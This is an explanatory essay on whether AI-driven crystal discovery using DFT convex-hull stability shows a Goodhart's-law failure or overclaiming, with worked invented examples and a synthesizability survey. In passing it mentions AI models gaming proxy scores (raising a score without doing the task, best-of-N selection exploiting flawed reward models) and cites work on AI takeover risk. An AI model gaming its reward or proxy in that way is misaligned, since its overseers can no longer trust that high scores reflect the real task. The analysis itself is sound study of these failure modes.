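# Failed proxy or oversold filter? Computed stability, Goodhart's law and AI-driven materials discovery

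## What computed stability measures and what it leaves out

Materials discovery is the search for solids that nobody has made before and that could be useful, for instance in batteries or solar cells. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) estimates that experimenters have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements and that simulations have covered about ten million, while simple rules of chemical bonding would allow more than ten billion materials made of four elements. Since 2023, AI systems have proposed hundreds of thousands of new crystals. The best-known list comes from GNoME, a system built at Google DeepMind, whose developers kept the crystals that came out as stable in a quantum-mechanical calculation.

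Chemists objected that many of the crystals computed to be stable would look different in reality, were already known or had no evident use. Some readers see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people select heavily for it. A less dramatic reading is that the calculation was always a rough filter with documented limits, and some people overstated its results. Choosing between these readings requires understanding what the calculation measures, because "stable" has a narrow technical meaning in this literature.

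### From total energy to formation energy

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, defined by its composition (which elements, in what proportions) and its structure (how the atoms are arranged). The smallest repeating block is called the unit cell. Density functional theory (DFT) is an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of such a cell, normally at absolute zero. Tracking how every electron repels every other would take far too much computation, so DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space. One term in the theory, the exchange-correlation energy, has no known general formula, so every practical calculation uses an approximation to it, which physicists call a functional. The program also moves the atoms until the forces on them are almost zero, so the energy it returns is for a resting arrangement near the one it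 was given.

The total energy means little by itself. What matters first is the formation energy, the energy change on forming the compound from its elements:

$$\Delta E_f = E - \sum_i n_i \mu_i$$

Here $E$ is the compound's total energy, $n_i$ the number of atoms of element $i$, and $\mu_i$ the energy per atom of that element in its pure form. The Materials Project is a large public database, and its methods guide, *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, uses the example of barium titanate, BaTiO₃. It subtracts the energy of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms from that of the compound, then divides by five to get a figure per atom. The usual unit is the millielectronvolt (meV) per atom. For scale, the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV.

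### The convex hull in a two-element example

A negative formation energy shows that a compound will not decompose into its pure elements, but it could still decompose into other compounds. Chemists therefore compare the compound's energy with the convex hull, the set of phases, or mixtures of phases, with the lowest energy at each composition of the chosen elements. A phase here is a solid with a particular composition and structure. The hull distance is how far the compound's computed energy lies above the hull.

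Two imaginary elements, A and X, form two known compounds, AX with a formation energy of −1,000 meV per atom and AX₃ with one of −520. On a plot of energy against the share of X atoms, the hull is made of the straight lines that join the lowest points, from pure A to AX, from AX to AX₃, and from AX₃ to pure X. Each point on a line gives the energy of a mixture of the phases at that line's ends.

Now suppose someone proposes A₃X and calculates a formation energy of −450 meV per atom. The hull at that composition is at −500, the energy of a mixture with half its atoms in pure A and half in AX. A₃X is therefore 50 meV above the hull, even though its formation energy is well below zero. A second candidate, A₂X₃, has a calculated formation energy of −848, and the hull at its composition is at −808. It is 40 meV below the most stable known alternative, so it counts as stable and the hull must now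 pass through it.

AX₃ is no longer on the redrawn hull. The line from A₂X₃ to pure X crosses its composition at −530 meV, and AX₃, at −520 meV, lies 10 meV above that line.

| Phase | Share of X atoms | Formation energy (meV/atom) | Against the old hull (meV/atom) | Hull distance after A₂X₃ joins (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃X (candidate) | 0.25 | −450 | 50 above | 50 |
| AX | 0.50 | −1,000 | on it | 0 |
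| A₂X₃ (candidate) | 0.60 | −848 | 40 below | 0 |
| AX₃ | 0.75 | −520 | on it | 10 |

AX₃ itself did not change, only the set of phases it was compared with. "Stable" always means stable against the phases considered so far. Adding competitors can only raise a compound's hull distance or leave it the same, so missing phases can only make the compound look more stable than it is. Bartel (2022), in *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, notes that a value computed in 2021 may differ by 2031 because chemists have found new phases in the meantime. He expects this more often for compounds of many elements, where undiscovered phases probably outnumber known ones by a wider margin.

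Bartel also distinguishes the hull distance, which is zero for every stable compound, from the decomposition energy, which measures how far a stable compound is from instability. For A₂X₃, the decomposition energy is −40 meV per atom, measured against a hull drawn without A₂X₃, so an error of 50 meV could lead to it being classified as unstable. Of 85,014 compounds that Bartel drew from the Materials Project, each in its lowest-energy structure, about 55% had a negative formation energy but sat above the hull, meaning they were stable against separating into their elements but not against decomposing into competing phases.

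A compound above the hull can still persist, because atoms in a solid move with difficulty and the change to the lower-energy mixture may be too slow. Chemists call such a compound metastable. Diamonds, for example, last even though graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure. Many compounds made in laboratories are metastable, which is one reason screeners rarely require a hull distance of exactly zero. Bartel, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability*, found cut-offs between about 20 and 200 meV per atom in common use.

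### Where the known phases come from

Most of the comparison relies on two databases. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is mainly a record of experiments. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German information institute, manages and checks it. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains more than 320,000 structures. The Materials Project, launched in 2011 and led from Berkeley Lab in California, is a collection of calculations. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (Horton, Huck and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 178,627 materials. Many of their structures come from the ICSD and other experimental records, and others are predicted materials that nobody has made.

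The overlap between the two is incomplete for disordered crystals, meaning here those in which two or more elements share the same crystallographic site at random, so that a position that holds nickel in one cell may hold cobalt in the next. A DFT calculation repeats one unit cell exactly, so each site needs a definite occupant. Horton and colleagues explain that many disordered compounds known from experiment can enter the Materials Project only after someone constructs an ordered approximation, and that more than one approximation is possible. A search of the Materials Project alone can therefore miss a known compound, or return it as an ordered structure that no laboratory has observed.

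### How far to trust the energy

The choice of functional is the first source of error. PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof, is the standard choice. It uses the electron density and how steeply the density changes from point to point. The newer r2SCAN also uses the electrons' kinetic energy at each point and takes more computing time. In much of this work, "PBE" refers to the functional plus some corrections. In the Materials Project's scheme, which GNoME's developers followed, these are a correction known as the Hubbard U for eight transition metals in oxides and fluorides, and empirical adjustments to the energies.

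*Testing the r2SCAN density functional for the thermodynamic stability of solids* (Kothakonda, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) compared PBE and r2SCAN with measurements on 987 compounds. For formation energies, the average error was 194 meV per atom with PBE and 83 with r2SCAN. But when the competing phases were all compounds, with no pure element among them, both erred by only about 35, close to the experimental uncertainty of 30, because similar errors on the two sides of the comparison cancel. This is also the most common case. Bartel and colleagues classified 56,791 compounds in the Materials Project and found that 63% competed only with other compounds. For compounds made purely of transition metals, PBE gave better formation energies than r2SCAN.

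So hull distances are much more reliable than formation energies, and the more computationally demanding functional is not a simple upgrade. But the test compounds all had measured heats of formation, so the figures don't directly measure the error for compounds that nobody has made. An error of 35 meV per atom is also still large compared with the 40 meV per atom by which the imaginary A₂X₃ qualified as stable. The energy differences between polymorphs, which are different structures of the same composition, can be even smaller, sometimes a few meV per atom.

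The reference line also depends on such choices. *Periodic Trends in Oxygen Vacancy Formation Energies Across Binary Main-Group Metal Oxides* (2026) describes the default hull in the Materials Project's September 28, 2026 release as combining r2SCAN and PBE-type energies. Some of the oxides in that study have a different hull distance on an r2SCAN-only hull.

### What absolute zero leaves out

At any real temperature, stability is determined by the Gibbs energy, $G = H - TS$, where $H$ is the enthalpy (for solids, nearly the same as the energy), $T$ the temperature and $S$ the entropy, roughly a count of the ways the atoms can arrange themselves and move. The DFT figure has no $TS$ term, which is often tolerable at room temperature. Bartel and colleagues calculated that vibrations and stored heat shift formation enthalpies by about 7 meV per atom on average between absolute zero and 298 K,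 though that figure excludes entropy. But chemists usually make solids in furnaces, at much higher temperatures. For aluminium oxide, Bartel's review puts the formation energy near −3.4 electronvolts per atom at absolute zero and the Gibbs formation energy near −2.8 at 1,000 K, a shift of about 600 meV per atom. Most of that shift cancels when every phase in the comparison is a solid, but much less cancels when a gas such as oxygen takes part.

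Vibrations also matter because a computed structure can have a low energy and still shift into another structure when its atoms are slightly displaced. Physicists call this dynamical instability, and detecting it takes a separate calculation of how the crystal vibrates. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026) lists dynamical and mechanical criteria for stability alongside the thermodynamic one, but follows convention in focusing mainly on thermodynamic stability.

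A calculation that places an ordered crystal on the hull has also usually not compared it with a disordered version of the same composition. Random mixing of atoms raises the entropy, which favours the disordered version more as the temperature rises. Bartel's review, published the year before GNoME, named configurational entropy (the kind that mixing produces) as the main contribution that stabilises disordered materials and warned that it can reshape the hull.

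### From a low energy to a useful new material

A compound is synthesizable if someone can make it by a practical route, whatever its computed stability. The hull distance does not account for reaction speed or for the precursors, the starting substances that a chemist mixes and heats. A reaction can stall at an intermediate compound that forms faster than the target. Bartel notes that some compounds on the hull are extremely hard to make, while many above it have been made.

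The calculation also doesn't measure novelty or usefulness. A compound with a hull distance of zero may have been known for decades, and checking requires a search of the ICSD and the literature. Whether a compound is useful depends on its properties and surroundings. Bartel gives the example of Li₃PS₄, a candidate electrolyte for lithium batteries. In contact with a lithium reservoir, it is computed to be stable at 2.1 volts, but it decomposes at 0 volts and at 3 volts.

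Discovery projects that use AI add another proxy at the start of the chain. DFT is too slow to run on every candidate, so a model trained on earlier DFT results first estimates each candidate's energy, and the promising ones go on to DFT. The full chain is then learned model → DFT energy → real stability → synthesizability → useful new material. At each arrow, people select on the item to the left because the item to the right takes longer or costs more to establish.

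The first link, between model predictions and DFT, is strong, and researchers measure it constantly. Riebesell and colleagues built a public test, Matbench Discovery, in which models must pick out the stable crystals from about 215,000 candidates, roughly 15% of which DFT places on or below the known hull. As of April 2026, Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* showed that about 93% of the leading model's "stable" picks were also stable according to DFT, with an average energy error of 18 meV per atom. False positives remain because many candidates lie close to the hull, where even a small error can change whether a crystal is classified as stable.

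Running DFT on the model's picks catches those mistakes, and so properly tests the first link, but it doesn't test the others. If PBE makes some family of compounds look too stable, the model learns that bias from its training data and the PBE recheck repeats the error. A recheck with r2SCAN tests part of the second link by replacing one approximation with another, but it still treats the crystal as ordered and at absolute zero. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, examined 139,541 GNoME crystals for which both the energies and the hull had r2SCAN values, and found about 13% above the hull. The share ranged from 4% for one class of four-element metallic compounds to 31% for four-element oxides that contain a metal from the scandium-to-zinc row and no lanthanide. The study is a single-author preprint,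 and GNoME's developers chose which crystals to recompute. It also measures only how often the two methods disagree, and given the results of Kothakonda and colleagues, we can't assume that r2SCAN is right whenever they do.

Beyond that point, the evidence has to come from laboratories. Bartel notes that scientists publish their successful syntheses but rarely their failed ones, so the record gives only a weak idea of how often attempts to make a compound with a good hull distance have failed.

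## Goodhart failure and overclaiming: how to tell them apart

Any imperfect filter lets some bad candidates through, so finding unstable or already known compounds on a list of "stable" ones doesn't show whether Goodhart's law was at work or someone oversold a sound method. Telling the two apart requires knowing what happens when people select harder and what they said about the results.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

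The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had monetary policy in mind, but the term now covers several different problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. It says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse.

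*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first listed the four types, illustrates them with basketball, using height as a proxy for ability. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for its errors, so the goal improves less than the proxy suggests. Tall people play better on average, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. In extremal Goodhart, hard selection reaches cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a correlation that doesn't run in the assumed direction, for example by taking up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the proxy for their own aims, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

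The causal and adversarial variants mostly don't apply to screening crystals, because nobody alters a crystal to lower its computed energy and crystals can't game the screen. If a funder paid research groups for each crystal on the hull, the researchers' behavior might bring both variants back. The regressional and extremal variants still apply because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, they require selection but no intervention.

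Extremal Goodhart comes in two forms. In "model insufficiency", people simplify a relationship they learned from ordinary cases, and the terms they dropped become important at the extremes. A density functional that works well for familiar compounds but badly for exotic ones would be an example. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. Hull distances plausibly have such a boundary between combinations of elements that chemists have explored thoroughly and those for which most of the competing phases are still missing from the databases.

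### Why a filter is enough

Goodhart's law can apply to selection as well as to systems that learn, such as an AI model that finds ways to raise its score without doing the task. GNoME's stability screen is a form of selection, since it uses DFT results to discard candidates and learns nothing at that step. Manheim and Garrabrant treat selection as a cut-off that keeps every case whose proxy value reaches a chosen threshold, and they show that this can be enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares training, selection and prompt revision as ways of optimizing language models, and likewise concludes that keeping the high scorers can be enough to concentrate a scorer's mistakes, and that a larger pool exposes rarer ones.

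Selection pressure depends on the share of candidates that survives. Keeping a thousand candidates out of a million is much stronger selection than keeping a thousand out of ten thousand, even though the resulting lists are the same length.

Filtering is also limited to what someone put into the pool. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for language models. For a broad class of reward distributions, picking the best of a limited number of samples avoids the severe Goodhart failures that can occur when developers train a model on the reward, even if they penalise it for drifting from its starting behaviour.

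### An invented pool of candidates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the true hull distances in a large pool of candidates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 meV per atom and a standard deviation of 60 meV per atom. "True" here means the value for the real material with every competing phase counted, so a compound at zero or below is stable. DFT returns the true value plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom.

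A candidate comes out at exactly 0. Its expected true value isn't 0, because the pool holds many more candidates above 0 than below it, and more of them reach 0 by a lucky error than by an unlucky one. For normal distributions, the expected true value $T$ at a computed value $m$ is

$$E[T \mid m] = 100 + \frac{60^2}{60^2 + 30^2}\,(m - 100) = 100 + 0.8\,(m - 100)$$

At $m = 0$ this gives an expected true value of 20 meV per atom. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 27 meV, which leaves a 23% chance that the compound is really stable. At $m = -50$, the expected true value is −20 and the chance is 77%. Lowering the computed value by 50 meV lowers the expected true value by 40 meV, so better computed values still mean better compounds on average, but by less than the computed values suggest.

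A screen keeps every candidate past the cut-off, not just those at one computed value. In this pool, about 5% of candidates are really stable. About 7% have a computed value of zero or below, and 52% of those are really stable. A supporter of the screen could correctly say that it raised the share of stable compounds elevenfold, and a critic could correctly say that nearly half its picks are wrong. A cut-off of −50 lets through only 1.3% of the pool, but 89% of those picks are really stable.

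This is regressional Goodhart by itself. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls it by far the most benign of the four variants, since the candidate with the best proxy value is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the harm as predictable disappointment and notes that a Bayesian estimate removes it by pulling each value back towards what is typical for the pool. The formula above is such an estimate, so reporting its 23% chance of stability at a computed value of zero would not lead to predictable disappointment. But the correction needs the distribution of true values, which is known here only because the pool is imaginary.

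It would also help to choose materials with one proxy and estimate how good the choices are with a second proxy whose errors are independent. Rechecking with r2SCAN partly does this, but r2SCAN shares some of PBE's errors.

Even a uniform error can matter when a screen has a fixed cut-off, as hull-distance screens usually do. Wahi notes that a proxy that is off by a constant ranks everything as the goal would, so selecting the top few does no harm. But if DFT made every compound look 20 meV too stable, too many candidates would pass a fixed cut-off, and a smaller share of them would be stable.

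### A flawed minority

Now suppose that everything else stays the same, including the random error, but DFT also makes 5% of the candidates look 60 meV per atom more stable than they are. These candidates might belong to a chemical family for which the functional is biased.

| Computed value (meV/atom) | Expected true value, random error only | Chance of real stability, random error only | Flawed share | Expected true value with the flawed 5% | Chance of real stability with the flawed 5% |
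|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23% | 12% | 26 | 20% |
| −50 | −20 | 77% | 21% | −10 | 64% |
| −100 | −60 | 99% | 34% | −44 | 88% |

Flawed candidates make up 5% of the pool but about a third of the candidates with a computed value of −100 meV. To reach that value, an ordinary candidate has to be 200 meV below the average for its group, while a flawed one has to be only 140 meV below. The bell curve is so steep there that a flawed candidate is almost ten times as likely to reach it. Stricter selection still helps, although the benefit of another 10 meV in the computed value drops from 8 meV to no less than 6.4 meV.

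However, that depends on the size of the flaw. If it were 200 meV per atom instead of 60, the flawed share at 0, −50 and −100 would be 5%, 33% and 82%, and the chance of real stability would rise from 22% to 52%, then fall to 18%. The candidates that looked best would be less likely to be stable than the middling ones. In this pool, the expected true value starts to worsen over some range of computed values once the flaw exceeds about 134 meV per atom. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even smaller example, in which an AI model gives one of three answers. The worst answer appears only 2% of the time but has the highest proxy score. Proxy score and quality are correlated across the answers people usually see, but choosing the highest score selects the worst answer.

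This kind of enrichment differs from extremal Goodhart. A flawed candidate carries the same extra error whether its computed value is 200 or −100, so selection changes how many flawed candidates are among the picks, but not how misleading the proxy is for each one. A random sample of 200 candidates would contain about ten flawed ones on average, and one could then work out the expected share at any cut-off. In extremal Goodhart, that check would find little or nothing, because the error appears only among the cases that hard selection reaches. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warn that a proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak selection.

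In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) quantify that warning for the practice of generating $N$ answers and returning the highest-scoring one. A defect that affects only the top thousandth of the ranking has little effect until $N$ approaches a thousand. They also conclude that no finite pool can establish that the proxy will remain reliable under harder selection than the pool allows.

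The border between enrichment and extremal Goodhart isn't sharp. Manheim and Garrabrant count an ignored cause as model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart, when its distribution differs from that of the noise people assumed. By that definition, someone who assumed only random error in the pool above would have an extremal failure, even though the flawed candidates were in the pool from the start and sampling could have found them. So whether a failure counts as extremal depends partly on what people had checked.

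The damage enrichment can do is also limited. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which picks at random from the best fraction $f$ of a trusted pool instead of taking the single best item. A screen that keeps everything past a cut-off is more like this than like a search for the single lowest energy. If the proxy overrates the pool's members by $c$ on average, it overrates the picks by at most $c/f$ on average. In the invented pool, the 60 meV flaw averages 3 meV over all candidates, so it can average at most 30 meV among the top tenth. The actual figure is about 10 meV. For the top hundredth, the bound is 300 meV, which is uninformative because the flaw itself is only 60 meV.

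### When selecting harder is useless or harmful

In both versions of the pool, the outcome depended on how often the proxy makes very large errors. These errors form the tail of the error distribution. A normal distribution has a thin tail, so errors of five standard deviations almost never occur, whereas a power-law distribution has a thick tail, so huge errors are only uncommon.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the goal plus an independent error, $M = G + \xi$, and ask how well $M$ still tracks $G$ among the top scorers. They obtain different answers for different tails:

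- With normal errors and a normal goal, the correlation among the top scorers fades to zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising.
- With exponential errors, which have a thicker tail, and a goal that has a maximum, the expected goal levels off. Further selection is useless but harmless, which they call weak Goodhart.
- With power-law errors and the same kind of goal, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative, which they call strong Goodhart. The expected goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends up back at the average of the unselected pool.

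The last result holds because a huge proxy value almost always comes from a huge error when the goal has a maximum and huge errors are merely uncommon. Such a value therefore carries almost no information about the goal.

For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a strict rule of thumb. A proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting only about the top half, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the first invented pool the correlation is only 0.89, yet selecting the top 1% works well because the errors are normal. One therefore can't tell how hard to select from the overall correlation without also knowing the error's tail. The goal's tail matters too. When goal and error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is thicker, the proxy stays excellent. In one simulation where the error's tail was thicker, selection became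 harmful only at about one in four million.

All of that assumes that the error is independent of the candidate's quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It adds a "benign" category for cases where the correlation fades but the goal still approaches its maximum, and proves that normally distributed goals and errors belong there even when they are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. The invented pool meets this condition, and the paper's formula gives the same factor of 0.8. The paper also constructs a case where the largest errors fall on the worst candidates, so stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum. It uses "strong" only for this outcome, and by its definitions the independent power-law case above is "weak". Comparing labels across this literature therefore requires checking how each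 paper defines them.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar pattern for choosing the best of $N$ candidates. They also show that even normally distributed errors can make the selected candidates worse than random ones if the errors are most widely spread among poor candidates. This could happen with crystals if DFT were least reliable for the least stable compounds.

These theorems describe the limit of infinitely strong selection, and a real screen stops well short of it. The error in a real crystal's computed energy is also bounded. The theorems do show that the missing measurement is the thickness of the error distribution's tail. Published accuracy figures for DFT are mostly averages, like the error of about 35 meV per atom that Kothakonda and colleagues found for reactions among compounds. An average like that could come from a distribution with a thin tail or a thick one.

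Researchers disagree about how worrying the missing measurement is. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimization, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers should therefore limit optimization on principle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers the same mechanisms but concludes more modestly that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will face, and that not every proxy becomes harmful. The modest conclusion seems to fit crystals better, because chemists can make a sample of the candidates at several cut-offs and check whether results get worse. This would settle the question only for the range they tested.

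### The case for overclaiming

The rival account begins with what specialists had already written. Anelli, Engel and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized convex hull construction for materials discovery*, described the convex hull as the conventional screen and said that generating candidates is relatively easy, while identifying the ones chemists can make is a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Bartel's 2022 review covered missing phases and the entropy of mixing. *MatterGen* (2023), a preprint on a model that generates crystal structures, appeared in the same year as GNoME and states that hull distance alone "is not sufficient". It adds that tolerance for metastability ranges from a few meV per atom in compounds between metals to between 100 and 1,000 meV per atom in materials such as carbides and nitrides, and that hull distance may be inaccurate where chemists have explored little. *FlowMM*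 (2024), on another crystal generator, calls stability a "heuristic" for synthesizability. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) calls stability an effective preliminary filter but says that making the surviving candidates is still a major challenge.

If the field understands its tool this way, a hull-distance screen that turns a pool with few stable compounds into a shortlist with many has worked as intended. Part of the remaining gap is ordinary noise. The rest concerns things the calculation never covered, including disorder, reaction routes, novelty and usefulness. Selection can't break a relationship that didn't exist, so complaints about novelty or usefulness may not describe a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. The mistake would be to announce new materials when the evidence supports only ordered structures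 computed to lie on the hull at absolute zero.

Suppose a team ran DFT on a single crystal, chosen at random, found it on the hull and announced a new material. The announcement would go beyond the evidence in the same way, even though it involved no selection. An objection that applies equally to that team therefore doesn't depend on Goodhart's law.

People apply Goodhart's law too loosely when they count regressional effects alone as a failure. These effects occur wherever a proxy is imperfect, so by that standard every filter in science is a Goodhart failure and the label is uninformative. The charge should require more than predictable shrinkage, such as a flawed minority of candidates whose share grows under selection, or a region where the proxy stops working. But pointing to known limits isn't a complete defence, because someone who knows DFT's average error still doesn't know the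 failure rate among the top-ranked candidates.

### Three questions

The two accounts differ in ways that people can check.

| Question | Goodhart failure | Overclaiming alone |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proxy predict the goal worse as selection hardens? | Yes, by more than random error explains | No, or only by the expected shrinkage |
| Did specialists know of the gap beforehand? | Often not, or not its size among the selected candidates | Yes |
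| Would accurate wording remove the complaint? | No, the selected candidates are still worse than they should be | Yes |

The question about selection matters most, and it is easy to get wrong. In the first invented pool, the difference between computed and true values grows from 20 meV at a computed value of 0 to 40 at −100 because of shrinkage alone. The correlation between them falls from 0.89 in the whole pool to 0.61 among candidates at or below zero and 0.54 among those at or below −50, only because the shortlist covers a narrower range. Over the same steps, the share of truly stable compounds rises from 5% to 52% to 89%. So neither a growing gap nor a weak correlation within a shortlist proves failure. The test is whether the success rate at a stricter cut-off is lower than expected from random error, which requires results from at least two levels of selection.

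Prior knowledge of the gap is the weakest of the three tests. It matters because extremal failures tend to surprise people, while an overclaim leaves out something already on record. But a gap can be in the literature and still grow under selection. Specialists may know that disorder exists, for example, without knowing how common it will be among the best-scoring crystals. Prior knowledge does establish responsibility, since people who knew of a gap could have mentioned it.

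To apply the question about wording, one rewrites the claim to cover only what the method could establish, then checks which objections still apply. For example, "We discovered these materials" becomes "DFT places these ordered structures on the known hull". It no longer matters that some of the compounds were already known, because the rewritten claim doesn't depend on their being new. But if a large part of the list is wrong for one avoidable reason, that objection still applies, because a laboratory working from the list would waste its time however modest the announcement.

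Goodhart failure and overclaiming can occur in the same case. Suppose a team screens 10,000 candidates from the invented pool with the flawed 5% (the −60 meV version), keeps those at −50 or below, and announces 165 new stable materials. About 127 really are stable. Of the other 38, about 13 are ordinary candidates with lucky errors and 25 come from the flawed minority. The team overclaimed by presenting computed values as established facts. Selection also raised the flawed minority's share from 5% of the pool to 27% of the list, and the flaw accounts for most of the failures. More careful wording would correct the announcement but leave all 38 unstable compounds on the list. A check for the flawed family could remove the 25, but the announcement would still need rewording.

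The answers can also differ between goals. A screen might predict real stability well at every cut-off but never have predicted usefulness. For any actual list, one has to ask the three questions once about whether the compounds can be made, again about whether they are new, and again about whether they are useful.

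## Hull distance as a filter: how well it predicts what can be made

A common defence of computed screening is that a low hull distance is necessary but not sufficient for making a compound. To test whether it is necessary, researchers can check whether any compounds that chemists have made lie far above the hull. To test whether it is sufficient, they also need records of compounds that chemists tried and failed to make, and few such records exist.

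### How far above the hull known crystals lie

*The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability* (Sun, Dacek and colleagues, 2016) used DFT energies from the Materials Project for 29,902 crystals recorded in the ICSD. Of these, 50.5% (± 4 percentage points) were metastable. The median metastable crystal was 15 meV per atom above the hull, and 90% of the metastable crystals were within 67 meV per atom of it.

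A hull distance of exactly zero is therefore not necessary, since a screen that required it would have rejected half of these known crystals. It is harder to say whether a small hull distance is necessary, because the figure of 67 meV per atom depends on what the survey left out. Sun and colleagues first cut more than 150,000 ICSD entries to 29,902 by removing duplicates and crystals that DFT describes poorly, including disordered ones. They also found by manual inspection that roughly a fifth of ICSD entries, those with the highest energies, were hypothetical structures or unit cells that make no physical sense when repeated in a calculation. They therefore based the median and the percentile on the lowest-energy 80% of the metastable crystals, a step they describe as "coarse but necessary". With the discarded fifth included, about 14% of all the crystals lie more than 67 meV per atom above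 the hull, instead of about 5%.

The scale also varies with chemistry. Strong bonds can hold atoms in an unfavourable arrangement, so materials that have them can persist further above the hull. Nitrides, which are compounds of nitrogen, had a median of 63 meV per atom and a 90th percentile of 195. *Evaluating the synthesizability of metastable materials beyond the DFT convex hull*, a set of lecture slides by Sun, gives the example of copper nitride, Cu₃N, which chemists have made even though it lies 200 meV per atom above the hull. Nitrogen gas is inert because a triple bond holds each pair of atoms together. A plasma can split the pairs, and the single atoms then react with copper before they recombine.

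*Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad, 2025) gives a larger count that keeps the high-energy entries. It treats 44,541 crystals in the Materials Project as synthesised because they match ICSD entries. Of these, 7,132 (16%) lie at least 100 meV per atom above the hull, and the paper concludes that closeness to the hull is "neither necessary nor sufficient". But some of the 7,132 are more than 5,000 meV per atom above the hull, whereas formation energies are typically between 1,000 and 4,000. Those cases are more likely to be faulty entries than real syntheses, so the 16% is probably too high.

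*Thermodynamic limit for synthesis of metastable inorganic materials* (2018) offers a better candidate for a necessary condition. It sets an upper limit on a crystal's energy based on the amorphous state, in which the atoms have no repeating pattern, and describes laboratory synthesis of a polymorph above that limit as highly unlikely. The limit differs greatly between chemistries, and it agreed with what chemists knew about more than 700 polymorphs in 41 material systems.

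No single hull distance is a requirement for all materials, but a low one is a strong statistical guide to whether a material can be made. Part of this pattern arises because the hull is drawn from known compounds. If chemists know only one compound of two elements and its formation energy is negative, that compound is automatically on the hull, and any newly proposed compound is measured against it.

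### Low energy without a known synthesis

Sun and colleagues generated hypothetical polymorphs of binary oxides (oxygen plus one other element) by putting new elements into known crystal structures. Most had high energies, with a peak near 150 meV per atom, but many were in the same low range as polymorphs that chemists have observed. For iron oxide, Fe₂O₃, six hypothetical structures were within 100 meV per atom of the most stable one, and three of these six would hold their shape, according to a calculation of their vibrations.

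Sun and colleagues thought it more likely that most of the missing polymorphs cannot be made than that nobody has made them yet, because they focused on oxides such as those of zinc, titanium and iron, which chemists have studied under a wide range of conditions. They proposed that a metastable crystal is usually left over from conditions in which it was once the most stable form, such as high temperature, high pressure or very small particle size. Each of these can change the relative stability of two polymorphs by roughly 100 meV per atom, which would explain why known metastable crystals rarely lie much further above the hull. A low-energy structure that is not the most stable form under any conditions might be impossible to make.

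Sun's slides describe the mistake as a reversed implication. Horses have four legs, but an animal with four legs needn't be a horse. Similarly, most synthesised crystals have a low hull distance, but that doesn't mean chemists can make most crystals with a low hull distance.

The data from Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also contain 84,932 crystals with no ICSD match, 49,938 of them less than 100 meV per atom above the hull. About 43% of all crystals that pass this cut-off have a match, compared with 17% of those that fail and 34% of the whole collection. By this rough measure, crystals that pass are about two and a half times as likely as those that fail to be on record as synthesised, so the filter is useful but far from decisive.

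A tighter cut-off seems to help more. When Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues applied a limit of 50 meV per atom before running their own learned model, the share of picks with an ICSD match rose from roughly half to between 61% and 64%, but the share of known compounds they found fell from around 90% to between 70% and 74%. This suggests that stricter selection makes the proxy more reliable, at least down to 50 meV per atom. However, most of these crystals were also in the model's training data, and the test counts compounds that nobody has tried to make as failures.

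### A second thermodynamic measure and four learned models

Several groups have trained models to predict synthesizability directly. In *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, Schlesinger, Bartel and colleagues compared four of these models with the hull distance and with a second measure that accounts for the synthesis recipe.

The second measure, written Γ, covers problems that can arise when a chemist heats a mixture of precursors:

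$$\Gamma = 0.16\,\Delta G + 0.56\,C_1 + 0.28\,C_2$$

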